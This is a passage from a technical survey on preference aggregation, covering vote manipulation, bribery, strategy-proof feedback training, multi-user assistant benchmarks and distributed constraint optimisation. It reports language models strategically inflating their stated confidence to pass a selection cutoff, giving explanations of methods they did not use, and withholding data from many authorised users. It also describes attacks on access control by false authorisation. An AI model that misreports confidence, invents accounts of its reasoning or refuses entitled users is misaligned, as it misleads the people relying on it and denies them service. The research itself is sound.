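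Now user 1 swaps the levels they report for the coast in May and the town in May. The town wins the first vote with the support of users 1 and 3. All three users prefer May for the town, so the group goes there in May, an outcome user 1 really rates at 0.9.

User 1 gains from a false vote on the place because users 2 and 3 want a different month in the town than at the coast. If nobody's choice of month depended on the place, the false vote could only bring user 1 a worse place in the same month. A better voting order would not have prevented the lie, since all three users can already rank the places without knowing the month.

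Dalla Pozza and colleagues also ask how hard it is for a coalition of users to make a chosen outcome win. The problem is easy for the whole procedure if it is easy for every local rule, because the coalition can take the variables in order and work out how to make the desired value of each one win. If the problem is NP-complete for even one local rule, it is NP-complete for the whole procedure.

That second result offers less protection than it seems to, because sequential voting keeps the list of values for each variable short. Conitzer and Walsh point out that, with a fixed number of options and equal votes, the number of ballot combinations a coalition has to consider grows only polynomially with the coalition's size. Ten users who vote on three values have 3,003 combinations to try.

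### What it costs to buy a vote

The owner of the town's hotel might also try to influence the friends' decision by paying them to change their votes. Pini and colleagues studied this kind of bribery in 2013. A briber has a favourite outcome and a limited budget, and pays users to change their soft constraints so that this outcome becomes one of their best.

How much a user charges depends on how much has to change. In the fuzzy problem with variables x, y and z from the section on constraints, the user's best level is 0.5. The outcomes (b, b, a) and (a, a, b) both have level 0.2. To make (b, b, a) one of the best, the user has to raise one rating from 0.2 to 0.5. For (a, a, b), the user also has to raise another from 0.4 to 0.5. Pini and colleagues consider five ways of setting the price:

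- A flat fee is the same for any change.
- A distance price depends on how far the outcome is below the user's best level. In steps of 0.1, it is 3 for both outcomes.
- A second version multiplies the distance by a large number M and adds the number of ratings to change. With M = 5, the prices are 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 and 3 × 5 + 2 = 17.
- A third version adds the total size of the changes instead. It needs a larger M, and with M = 40 the prices are 3 × 40 + 3 = 123 and 3 × 40 + 4 = 124.
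- In sequential voting, a user can also charge separately for each variable, by the number of pairs of values that change places in the user's ranking.

The number M ensures that an outcome the user likes less always costs more, however few ratings have to change. An earlier version of the work, *Resistance to bribery when aggregating soft constraints* by Maran, Pini and colleagues, has no price per variable but includes a price based on both the number and the size of the changes.

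The table shows how hard it is for a briber to work out whether the budget is large enough when every user's constraints form a tree. "Hard" means NP-complete. The hardness proofs for the two prices with M require M to be larger than the number of variables times the number of users.

| Price | Sequential plurality | Sequential approval | Sequential Borda | Plurality on whole outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
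| Flat fee | Hard | Hard | Hard | Easy |
| Distance | Hard | Hard | Hard | Easy |
| Distance and number of changes | Hard | Hard | Hard | Easy if fuzzy, open if weighted |
| Distance and size of changes | Hard | Hard | Hard | Easy |
| Swapped pairs, per variable | Easy | Hard | Easy | Does not apply |

(The "Borda" rule in these papers adds up the users' levels for each value, so it is closer to the sum than to the usual Borda count.)

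Plurality on whole outcomes is easy to bribe because each user has one vote with one price. For each possible number of votes, the briber checks whether their favourite outcome can win with exactly that many. The briber may also pay a rival outcome's supporter to vote for a third outcome, if that is cheaper. There may be billions of outcomes, but with n users the briber needs to consider only the favourite, the outcomes that already have votes, and each user's n cheapest alternatives. A standard minimum-cost flow algorithm then finds the cheapest plan.

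When bribing a user in sequential voting costs a flat fee, the briber buys that user's votes on all variables at once and has to choose which users to bribe. Suppose five users vote on three yes-or-no questions, and the briber wants "yes" to win on all three but is one vote short on each. Bribing one user who votes "no" on all three is enough. If there is no such user, the briber needs a set of users whose "no" votes cover all three questions, and finding the smallest such set becomes hard when there are many users and questions.

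If users charge per variable, the briber can treat each variable as a separate, small purchase. Bribery is then easy under sequential plurality and Borda if the tie-breaking rule favors the briber. Both papers recommend sequential voting for its resistance to bribery, but this exception weakens the recommendation, since a briber may well be able to pay for one vote at a time.

### Whether hardness protects a vote

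A procedure is called "resistant" when it is NP-hard to influence. This follows a 1989 suggestion by John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick that even if every reasonable rule can be manipulated, users may have to be honest if finding a lie that works takes too long.

Under many voting rules, a user can quickly find a false ballot that makes a chosen outcome win, if one exists. To make outcome A win under Borda or Copeland, a single user can put A first and then fill each further place with any outcome that leaves A winning. If at some point no outcome fits, no ballot would have worked. Finding a successful lie is harder under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the outcome with the fewest first places. The problem is NP-hard even for one user if the number of outcomes can grow. Under Borda, it becomes NP-hard when two users have to coordinate their ballots.

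However, NP-hardness only means that some cases are difficult, and these may be rare. Walsh (2011), in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, collects evidence that typical cases are much easier. For Borda, a simple method finds a successful plan that uses at most one more manipulator than necessary. For instant-runoff voting, the running time of one algorithm grows with 1.62ᵐ, where m is the number of outcomes. With 20 outcomes, this factor is about 15,500, whereas there are 2.4 quintillion possible ballots. In Walsh's experiments, a method of this kind took a reasonable time even with hundreds of outcomes.

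Walsh also tested the veto rule, which picks the outcome with the fewest last places. If voters have different weights, a coalition may need to divide its last places evenly between two rivals. That is the same problem as splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals, which is NP-complete. Walsh did find hard cases when the other votes were almost identical and the election was close to a tie, but adding a single voter with unrelated preferences made them easy again.

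There is also a theoretical reason to expect few hard cases. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved that, for most rules that give points by position and many ways of generating random votes, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of voters almost never has enough influence to change the result, while a much larger one almost always does. With 10,000 voters, the hard cases are therefore mostly those with around 100 manipulators.

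Designers can make a rule harder to manipulate by combining it with another. For instance, they can pair off the outcomes in a preliminary round and let only the winner of each pair continue. Depending on when the voters learn the pairings, this can make plurality NP-hard or even PSPACE-hard to manipulate. But these results are again about the worst case.

AI systems often serve groups so small that a briber can solve even the worst case. With 20 users, there are about a million possible sets of users to bribe, and a computer can check them all quickly. General-purpose solvers have also improved since computational hardness was first proposed as a protection, and language models can often write a solver's input, as they did in the tests by Orvalho and colleagues.

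Hiding information may protect a vote better than computational hardness does. Most hardness results assume that the manipulator knows all the other votes. Maran and colleagues give the example of a Doodle poll for a meeting date, where a late voter can see the earlier votes and adjust to them. A system that hides the votes until the poll closes removes this advantage. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information, and found that Borda was relatively easy for the networks to exploit and instant-runoff voting was harder. Secrecy helps less when the system sums the users' reports, because a user can often gain by exaggerating without knowing exactly what the others reported.

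*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of how well language models manipulate elections. It consists of 600 small elections, in which a program checks every possible ballot to determine whether a voter could gain by lying. The test and baseline scores have been published, but there are no results for actual models, so the work does not yet show how well they would do.

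### Remedies and their costs

Each way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem gives up one of its conditions or adds something to the vote.

**Restricting preferences.** Choosing the middle voter's favourite is strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked along a line, as the friends' are. For the three remaining trips, the middle favourite is the coast in June, and Cai cannot shift it by naming a different favourite. Honesty doesn't get Cai a better result, because the rule ignores how strongly anyone feels. The rule also works only if the preferences fit a line. Conitzer and Walsh note that rejecting all ballots that don't fit would force some voters to lie.

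Gibbard showed in 1977 that a strategy-proof rule with lotteries must be a random mixture of rules in which a single user's ballot decides and rules in which only two fixed outcomes can win. The friends could draw a name and let that person choose. On average, this gives each of them the same score as the earlier plan of two coast trips in June for every town trip in May. But the draw can never select the town in June, and one time in three it gives Ben a trip worth 1 to him. They could instead draw two trips at random and hold a majority vote between them, which raises Ana's and Ben's averages to 8 each but lowers Cai's from 6 to 4.67.

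In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the group picks the outcome with the highest total, and each user pays for the loss that their report causes to everyone else. When all three friends are honest, leaving out any one of them would not change the winner, so nobody pays. Cai's lie moves the June trip from the coast to the town, which cuts Ana and Ben's combined points from 18 to 12. Cai would have to pay the equivalent of those 6 points to gain 2. The payments make honesty each individual's best strategy, but the friends must put a price on a point, and a point may be worth far more money to one friend than to another.

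**Limiting what users can report.** If the friends submit rankings and use the Borda count, Cai's best lie is to rank the town in June first, which only ties it with the coast in June. Under the sum, the corresponding lie gave Cai a four-point win. But rankings also prevent Cai from honestly expressing a strong objection.

### Strategic feedback to AI systems

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who compare a model's responses to help train it and who want the model to behave as they prefer. In one example, responses have two features, and one of two raters cares only about the first feature while the other cares only about the second. Response A has ½ of each feature, while response B has ¾ of the first and none of the second.

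If both raters are honest, A has a total value of ½ + ½ = 1 and B has ¾, so the model learns to give A. Suppose the first rater instead pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the second rater likes it. The two opinions cancel out, A's apparent total falls to ½, and the model learns to give B. The first rater's benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and the second rater's falls from ½ to 0. Methods that protect the worst-off rater are also open to manipulation, as least misery was with Ana. In the worst case, one strategic rater can destroy almost all the benefit of training by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

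By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a completely strategy-proof method must follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, such a method can therefore achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total, which is a tenth for ten raters, and more data does not improve this worst case.

Their compromise is approximately strategy-proof. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median across raters for every feature, and chooses behaviour that does well even if the estimates are somewhat off. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The proof assumes that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the model can produce any combination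 of features within certain limits. The second assumption fails if, for example, more detailed answers are always longer.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting what raters can report. According to the paper, if raters can say only which response they prefer, and not how strongly, the usual training method approaches a strategy-proof vote on separate issues. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) instead suggests collecting richer labels so that a model can distinguish groups with different views. The two proposals conflict because labels that carry more information about minorities also give raters more ways to exaggerate.

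Payments are another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes versions of VCG for training models, as well as peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's when there is no correct answer to check against. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) also points out that most payment schemes cover only a single round of data collection. Users of a navigation service that keeps learning from them, however, have time to build up influence and use it later.

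AI agents respond to such incentives too. In an experiment in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models reported their confidence in an answer while the answer and evidence stayed fixed. When the system used these reports only to select agents, average confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of the eligible agents moved above the selection cutoff. A payment rule that penalised inaccurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

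Voters can also manipulate public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes, because they can often tell which model wrote a response and then support their favourite. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) recommends verified accounts and checks for voters whose choices always help the same model. These checks are less effective if the false votes are spread over many people, and they miss people who vote honestly but keep submitting prompts that suit one model.

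Whoever collects the feedback can similarly influence what the model learns, without any false reports. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example with two raters who can each judge one response. Alice is the stricter of the two about health, and Bob about politics. If Alice judges the health response and Bob the political one, the model learns to call more responses unsafe than if they swap tasks, even though both raters do the same amount of work either way.

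Liu and colleagues simulated this with recorded judgements, using each person's past answers to decide who should judge what. In one test, 104 people each judged three responses from an AI assistant. When the collector ignored past answers in assigning the responses, the trained model flagged 15.6% of new responses as unsafe. When the collector used past answers to get strict judgements, the model flagged 72.4%. Most effects were much smaller. With a different selection of responses from the same data, the share flagged rose only from 0% to 5%. In a task about road hazards in videos, the collector could raise or lower the average predicted rating by about 3.5 points out of 100.

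A strategy-proof training method would not prevent this, because all the raters are honest. In the video task, fixing some of the assignments in advance by a public rule that ignored the raters' past answers reduced the gap between the models that the collector had steered in opposite directions. It did not reduce anyone's participation.

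## One AI assistant serving several users

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cai add an AI assistant to their group chat and ask it to book the trip. It has to track who wants what, combine their wishes into one booking, and not repeat what a friend told it in confidence. Developers still design most assistants for one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) describes how standard chat formats have a single "user" role for all human input, and how training teaches the model to satisfy that user. Software for groups therefore typically copies everybody's messages into one user message, with a name in front of each.

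AI companies rank an assistant's principals, the parties it answers to. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, name Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives each instruction an authority level. Such a ranking can settle a conflict between a developer and a user, but Ana, Ben and Cai are all users, so their disagreement needs a different kind of rule.

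### The formal problem

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the assistant's task as a constrained optimisation. It should choose the action a that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a), with a in F.

An action a can be a reply, a booking, or a decision to reveal something. Uᵢ(a) measures how well the action serves user i, and wᵢ is a weight of zero or more, set in advance. F is the set of permitted actions. It excludes any action that fulfills a request over a conflicting one from someone with more authority, and any action that reveals private information to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

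This adds hard constraints to the weighted sum from the section on aggregation rules, so it has the same limitation. No weights make it choose the town in June, the only trip that all three friends score above 5. A designer who wants that trip has to change F, for example by excluding every trip that anybody scores below 5. The authority constraint doesn't help here, because the three friends have equal standing. If this were a work trip and Ana were the manager, her request for the coast in May would win.

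### Tests with stated rules

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on a benchmark called Muses-Bench, in which the users are simulated employees of a company. It has three tasks:

- Instruction following. Two to ten users send requests, and the ones with more authority take precedence in a conflict. In one example, the chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue it. One part of the task scores which requests the model accepts. Another checks whether its response does what the accepted requests asked, such as staying under 100 words.
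- Access control. The model guards restricted information, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Other users may try to get it by claiming false authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role.
- Meeting scheduling. The model has to find a time that suits all the required participants. In half of the 216 cases they give their availability at the start, and in the other half the model has to ask for some of it.

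The table gives five models' scores out of 100. A model's score in the first column falls if it accepts requests it should refuse or refuses requests it should accept.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Serving authorised users | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
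| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 |

Nearly all the models carry out requests less accurately when the users' requests conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy drops from 94.2 to 86.8, GLM-5.3's from 94.2 to 91.2, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86 to 62. But the conflict may not be the only reason. Yang and colleagues also tested four models after removing the other users, so that each model received only one user's request. In the conflict cases, this was the request of the user with the most authority.

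| Model | Compatible, all users | Conflicting, all users | Compatible, one user alone | Conflicting, top user alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 73.6 | 87.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3 | 49.7 | 61.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 60.2 | 66.9 | 71.2 |

When the other users' requests are removed, most or all of the gap disappears for GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B, so those requests did interfere. Most of the gap remains for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, apparently because the requests in the conflict cases are harder in themselves. Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop may have the same cause, but the researchers did not run this control on it.

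Spelling out the rules in the prompt does not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues added a list of each user's authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B's score rose by 7.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also seems to have relied partly on job titles. Its score fell by 6.7 points when the prompt gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, while the other three models' scores hardly changed.

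In the access task, a model can get a perfect privacy score by refusing everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gives the restricted information to the wrong person, but it also withholds it from about 40% of the people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 serves more of them, but its privacy score falls from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. GPT-5.2 served 99.5% of authorised users when they talked to it alone, but only 60.3% when others were present. It leaked information in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker, but leaked nothing when legitimate users were also there. Testing it with one user at a time would therefore have been misleading about how it behaves in a group.

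Scheduling is the hardest task. Even the best model, GLM-5.3, succeeds in 80.1% of cases. In one failed case, Llama 3 70B announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 and listed a participant called Rupert as attending, although he could attend that day only at 11:00 or 14:00.

Yang and colleagues repeated the task with the same calendars and requirements, but with a single organiser who answered for everybody. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models they tried, which suggests that the calendars themselves are not the main difficulty. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when all the availability was known at the start. The models apparently struggle to remember which constraint belongs to whom, and success also falls as groups get larger. The exact percentages depend on the simulated participants, and success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them.

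All three tasks test whether a model follows rules that somebody else has set. The model must use the company hierarchy to choose between conflicting requests, use a list to determine who may see the data, and schedule meetings that every required participant can attend. Yang and colleagues state that they did not test how models combine preferences in general. A model with a perfect score on Muses-Bench might still handle the friends' trip badly, because the friends have no manager and no agreed rule.

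### Enforcing the rules outside the model

Many of these rules need no judgement, so a language model doesn't have to apply them. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built a system around the model that works in four steps:

1. An ordinary program looks up each user's authority and permissions.
2. A language model writes a plan for each user, such as granting a request, refusing it but offering other help, or deferring to a higher-ranking user.
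3. A separate model call answers each user. It gets that user's request and plan but not the other users' messages, so an attacker cannot slip instructions into somebody else's conversation.
4. Another program checks every reply. If a reply contains protected information that the user may not see, the program replaces it with a refusal. If a reply breaks a checkable instruction, such as a word limit, the program sends it back for revision.

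Fan and colleagues tried this on the first two tasks of Muses-Bench with four models. Privacy was perfect throughout, and DeepSeek V4 Pro served 99% of authorised users, up from 60%. When instructions conflicted, its accuracy rose from 87% to 97%, and that of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano rose from 31% to 78%. The system processes far more text because it makes a separate call for every user, but the calls run in parallel, and the access task took 11% less time than with a single model.

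The perfect privacy score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring counts a leak only if a reply contains one of the protected strings of text, and the final program already searches for those strings and removes them. A reply that gave a protected salary of 91,400 as "a little over ninety thousand" would pass both. This weakness affects the gain in accuracy less, since the final check contributed only 6.5 of the 47 points by which GPT-4.1 nano's score rose.

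Separate conversations work well if each user can get a separate answer. But meeting participants all need the same time, and Fan and colleagues did not test scheduling. The three friends also need a single trip, so a system that handles each conversation perfectly still needs a rule for combining what they say.

### When nobody has set a rule

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, examined what models do without such a rule. In each case two people have to agree on one of five options, and one of them asks the model for a recommendation. Here is one of the profiles, with the sums and the lower scores added:

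| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person asking | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lower score | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

The sum selects C and least misery selects D. Du collected 1,200 profiles for which these two rules select different options, half with random scores and half with real people's film ratings, plus 800 controls. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus answered each profile under three conditions, for a total of 18,000 responses. In the first condition, the person only asked for a recommendation. In the second, the person told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to ask if reasonable approaches led to different options. In the third, the person told the model to choose a reasonable approach itself and explain it briefly.

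When given no rule, the models picked an option for the two people in 93% to 98% of the cases where the rules disagreed. They picked one in 1 of 3,600 responses when the person had kept the choice, and in every response when the person had delegated it.

The models' restraint in the second condition is not very surprising, since the prompt told them what to do. They were still useful, because they nearly always explained which option each approach would select and asked which approach to use. When both people had the same favourite, the models usually recommended it without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in every case, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.5% and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 82.8%. But the first condition is the most realistic, as few people who want a restaurant for two will think to mention how to combine their preferences.

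Which option the pair gets depends on the model. The table shows the percentage of each model's recommendations that were the option with the highest sum. Almost all the other recommendations were the least-misery choice.

| Model | Random scores, no rule | Random scores, delegated | Film ratings, no rule | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
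| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

For the profile above, when the choice was delegated to them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, which is worth 1 to the person asking. Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D, which is worth 4 to that person.

When Du told the models which of the two rules to apply, all 1,500 answers were correct, so mistakes in arithmetic don't explain these differences. Du also ran the same prompt twice on 250 profiles, and the recommendation changed in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the models don't follow fixed rules of their own either. An aggregation rule gives the same result each time for a given profile, whereas these models behave more like a lottery with unknown odds. A user who dislikes the recommendation can also ask again and may get a different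 one.

The profiles were simple, with two people, five options and numerical scores on a scale that both people were assumed to share. A group chat in which people only partly state their preferences would leave more to the model's discretion.

### Larger groups and unreliable explanations

Each of Du's profiles contains only ten scores. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) gave models up to 400 scores, for eight people and 50 options, and told them which rule to apply. They tested four small models that run on an ordinary computer and are much weaker than current ones. The best, Phi-4, was almost always right with up to 80 scores, but its accuracy fell to 74% with 100 scores and 40% with 400, even though the researchers accepted any tied winner. Across the four models, accuracy was lowest for the least misery rule, at 58%.

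Phi-4's accuracy with 400 scores also fell from 40% to 16% when the prompt listed them by person, as they would arrive in a group chat, instead of by option. Three worked examples in the prompt raised its average accuracy on the larger tables from 57% to 85%. Newer models probably make far fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to rely on them for this, because a few lines of code can apply any of these rules correctly to a table of any size.

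The same three researchers also checked whether models describe their own method correctly. For *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), they asked four small models to recommend ten items to groups of four people and explain how they had chosen them, without giving a rule. Three of the models produced lists that were closest to those of the sum. Many explanations did mention averaging, which gives the same order as the sum when everybody has scored everything. But others cited something else:

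- With 25 items, 76% of Llama 3.1's explanations appealed to an item's popularity without saying what that meant.
- With 75 items, 75% of its explanations mentioned similarity between users or items.
- With 75 items, 64% of Mistral NeMo's explanations mentioned diversity, although the items had only numbers for names and no features apart from their scores.

These models either mixed several methods or described a method they had not used. A group given such an explanation could not tell which, so it could not check whether the recommendation was fair. These results also come from old, small models, and nobody has repeated the comparison with current models on the same groups.

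A more recent system uses a model to choose the rule. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) trained a model on 890 human judgements of how fair and satisfying a recommendation was for a group, and how likely its members were to agree on it. They kept another 262 for testing. For each new group, a program works out what each of six fixed rules would recommend. The model rates each recommendation five times, and the system uses the rule with the highest average rating, so the group can always learn which rule produced its result.

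The researchers then had 284 people judge restaurant recommendations for 16 imaginary groups of five. On a fairness scale from −3 to 3, the system scored 0.82, and the best fixed rule, which lets members choose in turn, scored 0.61. The overall difference in fairness between the methods was not statistically significant, but the system did significantly better than the sum in groups split into two camps. These ratings reflect what outsiders consider fair, and a member who ends up with a bad meal may disagree.

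### A procedure for designers

None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or later models, so the error rates may already be out of date. A more capable model would still need instructions on whose rule to follow, so the designer should establish who may set the rule before the assistant collects any scores. In a company, this could be the person responsible for the task. Yang and colleagues warn that going by seniority alone would reinforce existing differences in power, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions. Among friends, everyone should have a say, not only the person who types the request.

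The timing matters because friends who already know what each rule would select can easily end up choosing between trips instead of rules. Suppose the assistant has everyone's scores and, as Du's models did, reports what each approach would select. Majority voting selects the coast in May, the sum selects the coast in June, and least misery selects the town in June. Ana and Ben will both choose majority voting because it gives them their favourite trip, so Cai is outvoted on the rule as well as on the trip. If the friends settle the rule before they discuss places or months, none of them knows who will be in the minority, so each has a reason to want some protection for that person. A group that uses the assistant often can agree on a rule once and store it.

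Next, the designer has to decide what the users will learn about each other. Even if the assistant talks to each friend separately and stores the answers under that friend's name, the published result can reveal them. If the assistant announces the totals of 20, 22, 13 and 18, Ana and Ben can together subtract their own scores and find that Cai gave the four trips 0, 4, 10 and 6. With only two users, each can work out the other's scores alone. Similarly, if the assistant announces that the coast in May is impossible for one of the friends, Ana and Ben can tell that it means Cai, because the trip is possible for both of them. A filter that searches replies for confidential words would not catch these disclosures. Before the friends answer, the assistant should tell them what the others will see, and it may be better to publish only the winning trip and the rule used to choose it.

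After the assistant collects the scores, a program can use the test from the section on collecting preferences to decide whether the assistant needs to ask anything else. If the friends have not agreed on a rule and the reasonable rules select different trips, the assistant should ask all three friends which rule they want. It should describe the rules without naming the trips they select, although people who know each other's tastes may guess them. For a small decision such as a lunch order, a default rule is good enough, as long as the assistant names it and gives people time to object.

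Models that can apply the sum and least misery without error may still lose track of who said what, so the designer should leave as much as possible to ordinary programs. A program should look up permissions, apply the rule and check the final booking against every user's hard constraints. This check would have caught the 10:30 meeting that Rupert could not attend. The language model is still needed to turn messages into constraints, which each user should confirm, and to ask any remaining questions. It can also explain the result, but should use only the rule and figures that the program recorded. Otherwise, if Cai asks why the group is going to the coast, the model may give a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

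## Several AI agents deciding together

Ana, Ben and Cai could each have an AI agent and let the agents decide on the trip. A company could also ask nine language models whether a piece of code is correct and accept the majority answer. These are different tasks, though people call both voting. The friends' agents represent different interests, so Cai's agent isn't making a mistake when it votes against the coast in May. By contrast, each of the nine models' votes is evidence about whether the code is correct. A second copy of Ana's agent would give her an unfair extra vote, while a second copy of one of the nine models would be unfair to nobody but might add no evidence.

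### Minimising costs by exchanging messages

In distributed constraint optimisation, the agents keep their own constraints and exchange messages, so no central solver has to collect everybody's constraints. *New Algorithms for Functional Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2019) defines such a problem by its agents, its variables (each controlled by one agent), the variables' domains of possible values, and functions that score combinations of those values. The agents look for the outcome with the highest total score or, if the functions give costs, the lowest total cost.

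Suppose three delivery robots must each take the left (L) or right (R) corridor. Robots 1 and 2 can get in each other's way, and so can robots 2 and 3. The table gives the delays in minutes, with the lower-numbered robot's choice first.

| Choices | Robots 1 and 2 | Robots 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 5 | 3 |
| LR | 1 | 0 |
| RL | 3 | 1 |
| RR | 4 | 6 |

Each robot has only the delays that involve it. Robot 2 has both columns and could solve this small case alone, but in a longer chain no robot has all the delays. If the robots start with the entry with the shortest delay, robots 2 and 3 choose L and R with no delay. Robot 1's best choice is then R, for a total delay of 3 minutes.

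The Distributed Pseudo-tree Optimization Procedure (DPOP), which Petcu and Faltings published in 2005, finds a better outcome. It arranges the agents in a tree, here with robot 1 at the top and robot 3 at the bottom. The agents send costs up the tree and decisions down.

1. Robot 3 finds its best reply to each choice by robot 2. The best reply to L is R, with a delay of 0, and the best reply to R is L, with a delay of 1. It sends robot 2 these two delays.
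2. Robot 2 adds them to its own delays with robot 1. If robot 1 chooses L, then L costs 5 + 0 = 5 and R costs 1 + 1 = 2. If robot 1 chooses R, then L costs 3 + 0 = 3 and R costs 4 + 1 = 5. Robot 2 therefore sends robot 1 a 2 for L and a 3 for R.
3. Robot 1 chooses L and tells robot 2.
4. Robot 2 chooses R, its best reply to L, and tells robot 3, which chooses L.

The outcome is L, R, L, with a total delay of 1 + 1 = 2 minutes, the lowest of all eight combinations. The upward pass works like directional arc consistency from the section on constraints, except that it adds up delays and a different agent does each step.

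### Message size and privacy

Once the tree is in place, DPOP needs one cost message and one decision message per link, so four messages for the robots. However, the cost messages can become large. If robots 1 and 3 also got in each other's way, robot 3's best reply would depend on both other robots, and its cost message would need four numbers instead of two. *Solving Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems Using Logic Programming* (2017) gives the general limit on message size as dʷ, where d is the number of values per variable and w is the largest number of agents higher up that a message must account for. With ten agents, six values each and a constraint between every pair, the lowest agent has to send 6⁹, or about ten million, numbers.

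*Speeding Up Distributed Pseudo-tree Optimization Procedure with Cross Edge Consistency* (2019) uses hard constraints to remove impossible values before the agents build their messages. ADPOP, an approximate version of the Distributed Pseudo-tree Optimization Procedure (DPOP), limits how many variables a message may cover and drops the rest, which can make the outcome worse.

Keeping the constraints apart also protects privacy, but only partly. Robot 1 never sees the delays between robots 2 and 3, but it knows its own delays with robot 2 and receives the numbers 2 and 3. The 2 can only be 1 + 1, because the other option already has a delay of 5, so robot 1 learns that R adds one minute for robot 2 further down. The 3 must then be 3 + 0, so L adds no delay further down. Robot 1 has now worked out exactly what robot 3 told robot 2, though not the four delays behind it. *Protecting Privacy through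 Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (2014) builds on DPOP to give agents stronger protection.

Privacy also makes lying easier. If only robot 3 knew the delays between robots 2 and 3, it could report 10 instead of 1 for R. The robots would then choose R, L, R, which removes robot 3's one-minute delay and raises the total to 3.

### When the two sides pay different costs

So far each delay has been a single number for the pair. In the asymmetric version of the problem, the two sides of a constraint pay different costs. Suppose the delays between robots 1 and 2 divide as follows:

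| Choices | Robot 1's delay | Robot 2's delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| LR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RL | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| RR | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If robot 2 knows only its own delays, it replies to L with L (1 + 0 minutes rather than 1 + 1) and to R with R (0 + 1 minutes rather than 3 + 0). Either way, the three robots lose 5 minutes in total, although they could have lost only 2.

Robot 1 could tell robot 2 its delays, but it may want to keep them private. Or robot 2 could send its delays for all four combinations (1, 2, 3 and 1) and let robot 1 add its own. The totals are 5, 2, 3 and 5, so robot 1 finds the best outcome, which has a total of 2. But this message is twice as long and reveals more about robot 2. *PT-ISABB* (2019) presents an exact algorithm that combines messages like these with a search to solve the asymmetric version.

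Even an exact algorithm minimises only the total cost, so one agent may still bear most of it.

### Agents that negotiate in words

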